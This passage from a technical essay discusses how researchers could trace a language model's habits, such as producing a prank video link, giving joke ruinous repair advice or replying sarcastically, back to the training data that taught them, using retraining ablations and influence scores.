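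Somebody also has to decide which examples belong to the group. This is simple for a video code, since every example in the group contains it, but reworded versions of the System32 hoax have no such shared marker. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that reworded templates survive even aggressive deduplication.

### A link, a joke format and a sarcastic manner

The source of a bait link should be the easiest to establish if the researcher can retrain. The researcher could find copies of the link's code by exact search and sort them into pranks, placeholders and references to the song. They could then replace the code in one group at a time, train a small model on each version, and measure how often it produces the link after promising a video. They would also have to remove the groups in combination. If pranks and placeholders are each enough to teach the code,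 removing either one alone would change very little, and separate tests would wrongly suggest that neither was a source.

This is feasible at the scale Sindlinger and colleagues used, where all the experiments, including failed runs, took 1,730 hours of GPU time. A small model might not memorise the code from a few billion tokens of ordinary web text, but the researcher could add copies, as Wei and colleagues did with book passages for *Hubble*. Influence scores would mainly help find pages that also contribute but don't contain the code.

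A joke format, such as ruinous advice in the style of a repair guide, is closer to a grammar pattern. A researcher could write pairs of answers that differ only in whether the advice is a prank, score the training pages on the difference, and remove the highest-scoring pages to see whether the pranks become rarer. The grammar results suggest that this could work, though those pages would include a lot of related but sincere text. Ordinary repair guides among them may have contributed to the pranks, since a prank borrows their style. A control would be difficult because someone would have to find nearly all the prank advice in the training data to know which pages should have scored highly.

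Sarcasm is a poor fit for Sindlinger and colleagues' test, which needs a property that a filter can isolate and that comes from particular examples. Sarcasm probably meets neither condition. A ranking of individual posts would also be hard to trust, even if the method were exact. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, their rankings of individual blocks of text were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), but the broad pattern for each type of text stayed the same. Researchers could therefore measure how much a whole source, such as hardware forums, contributes to an assistant's sarcasm by training with and without it, much as Li and colleagues did with 4chan. But they can't reliably trace one rude reply about a monitor cable to the posts behind it.
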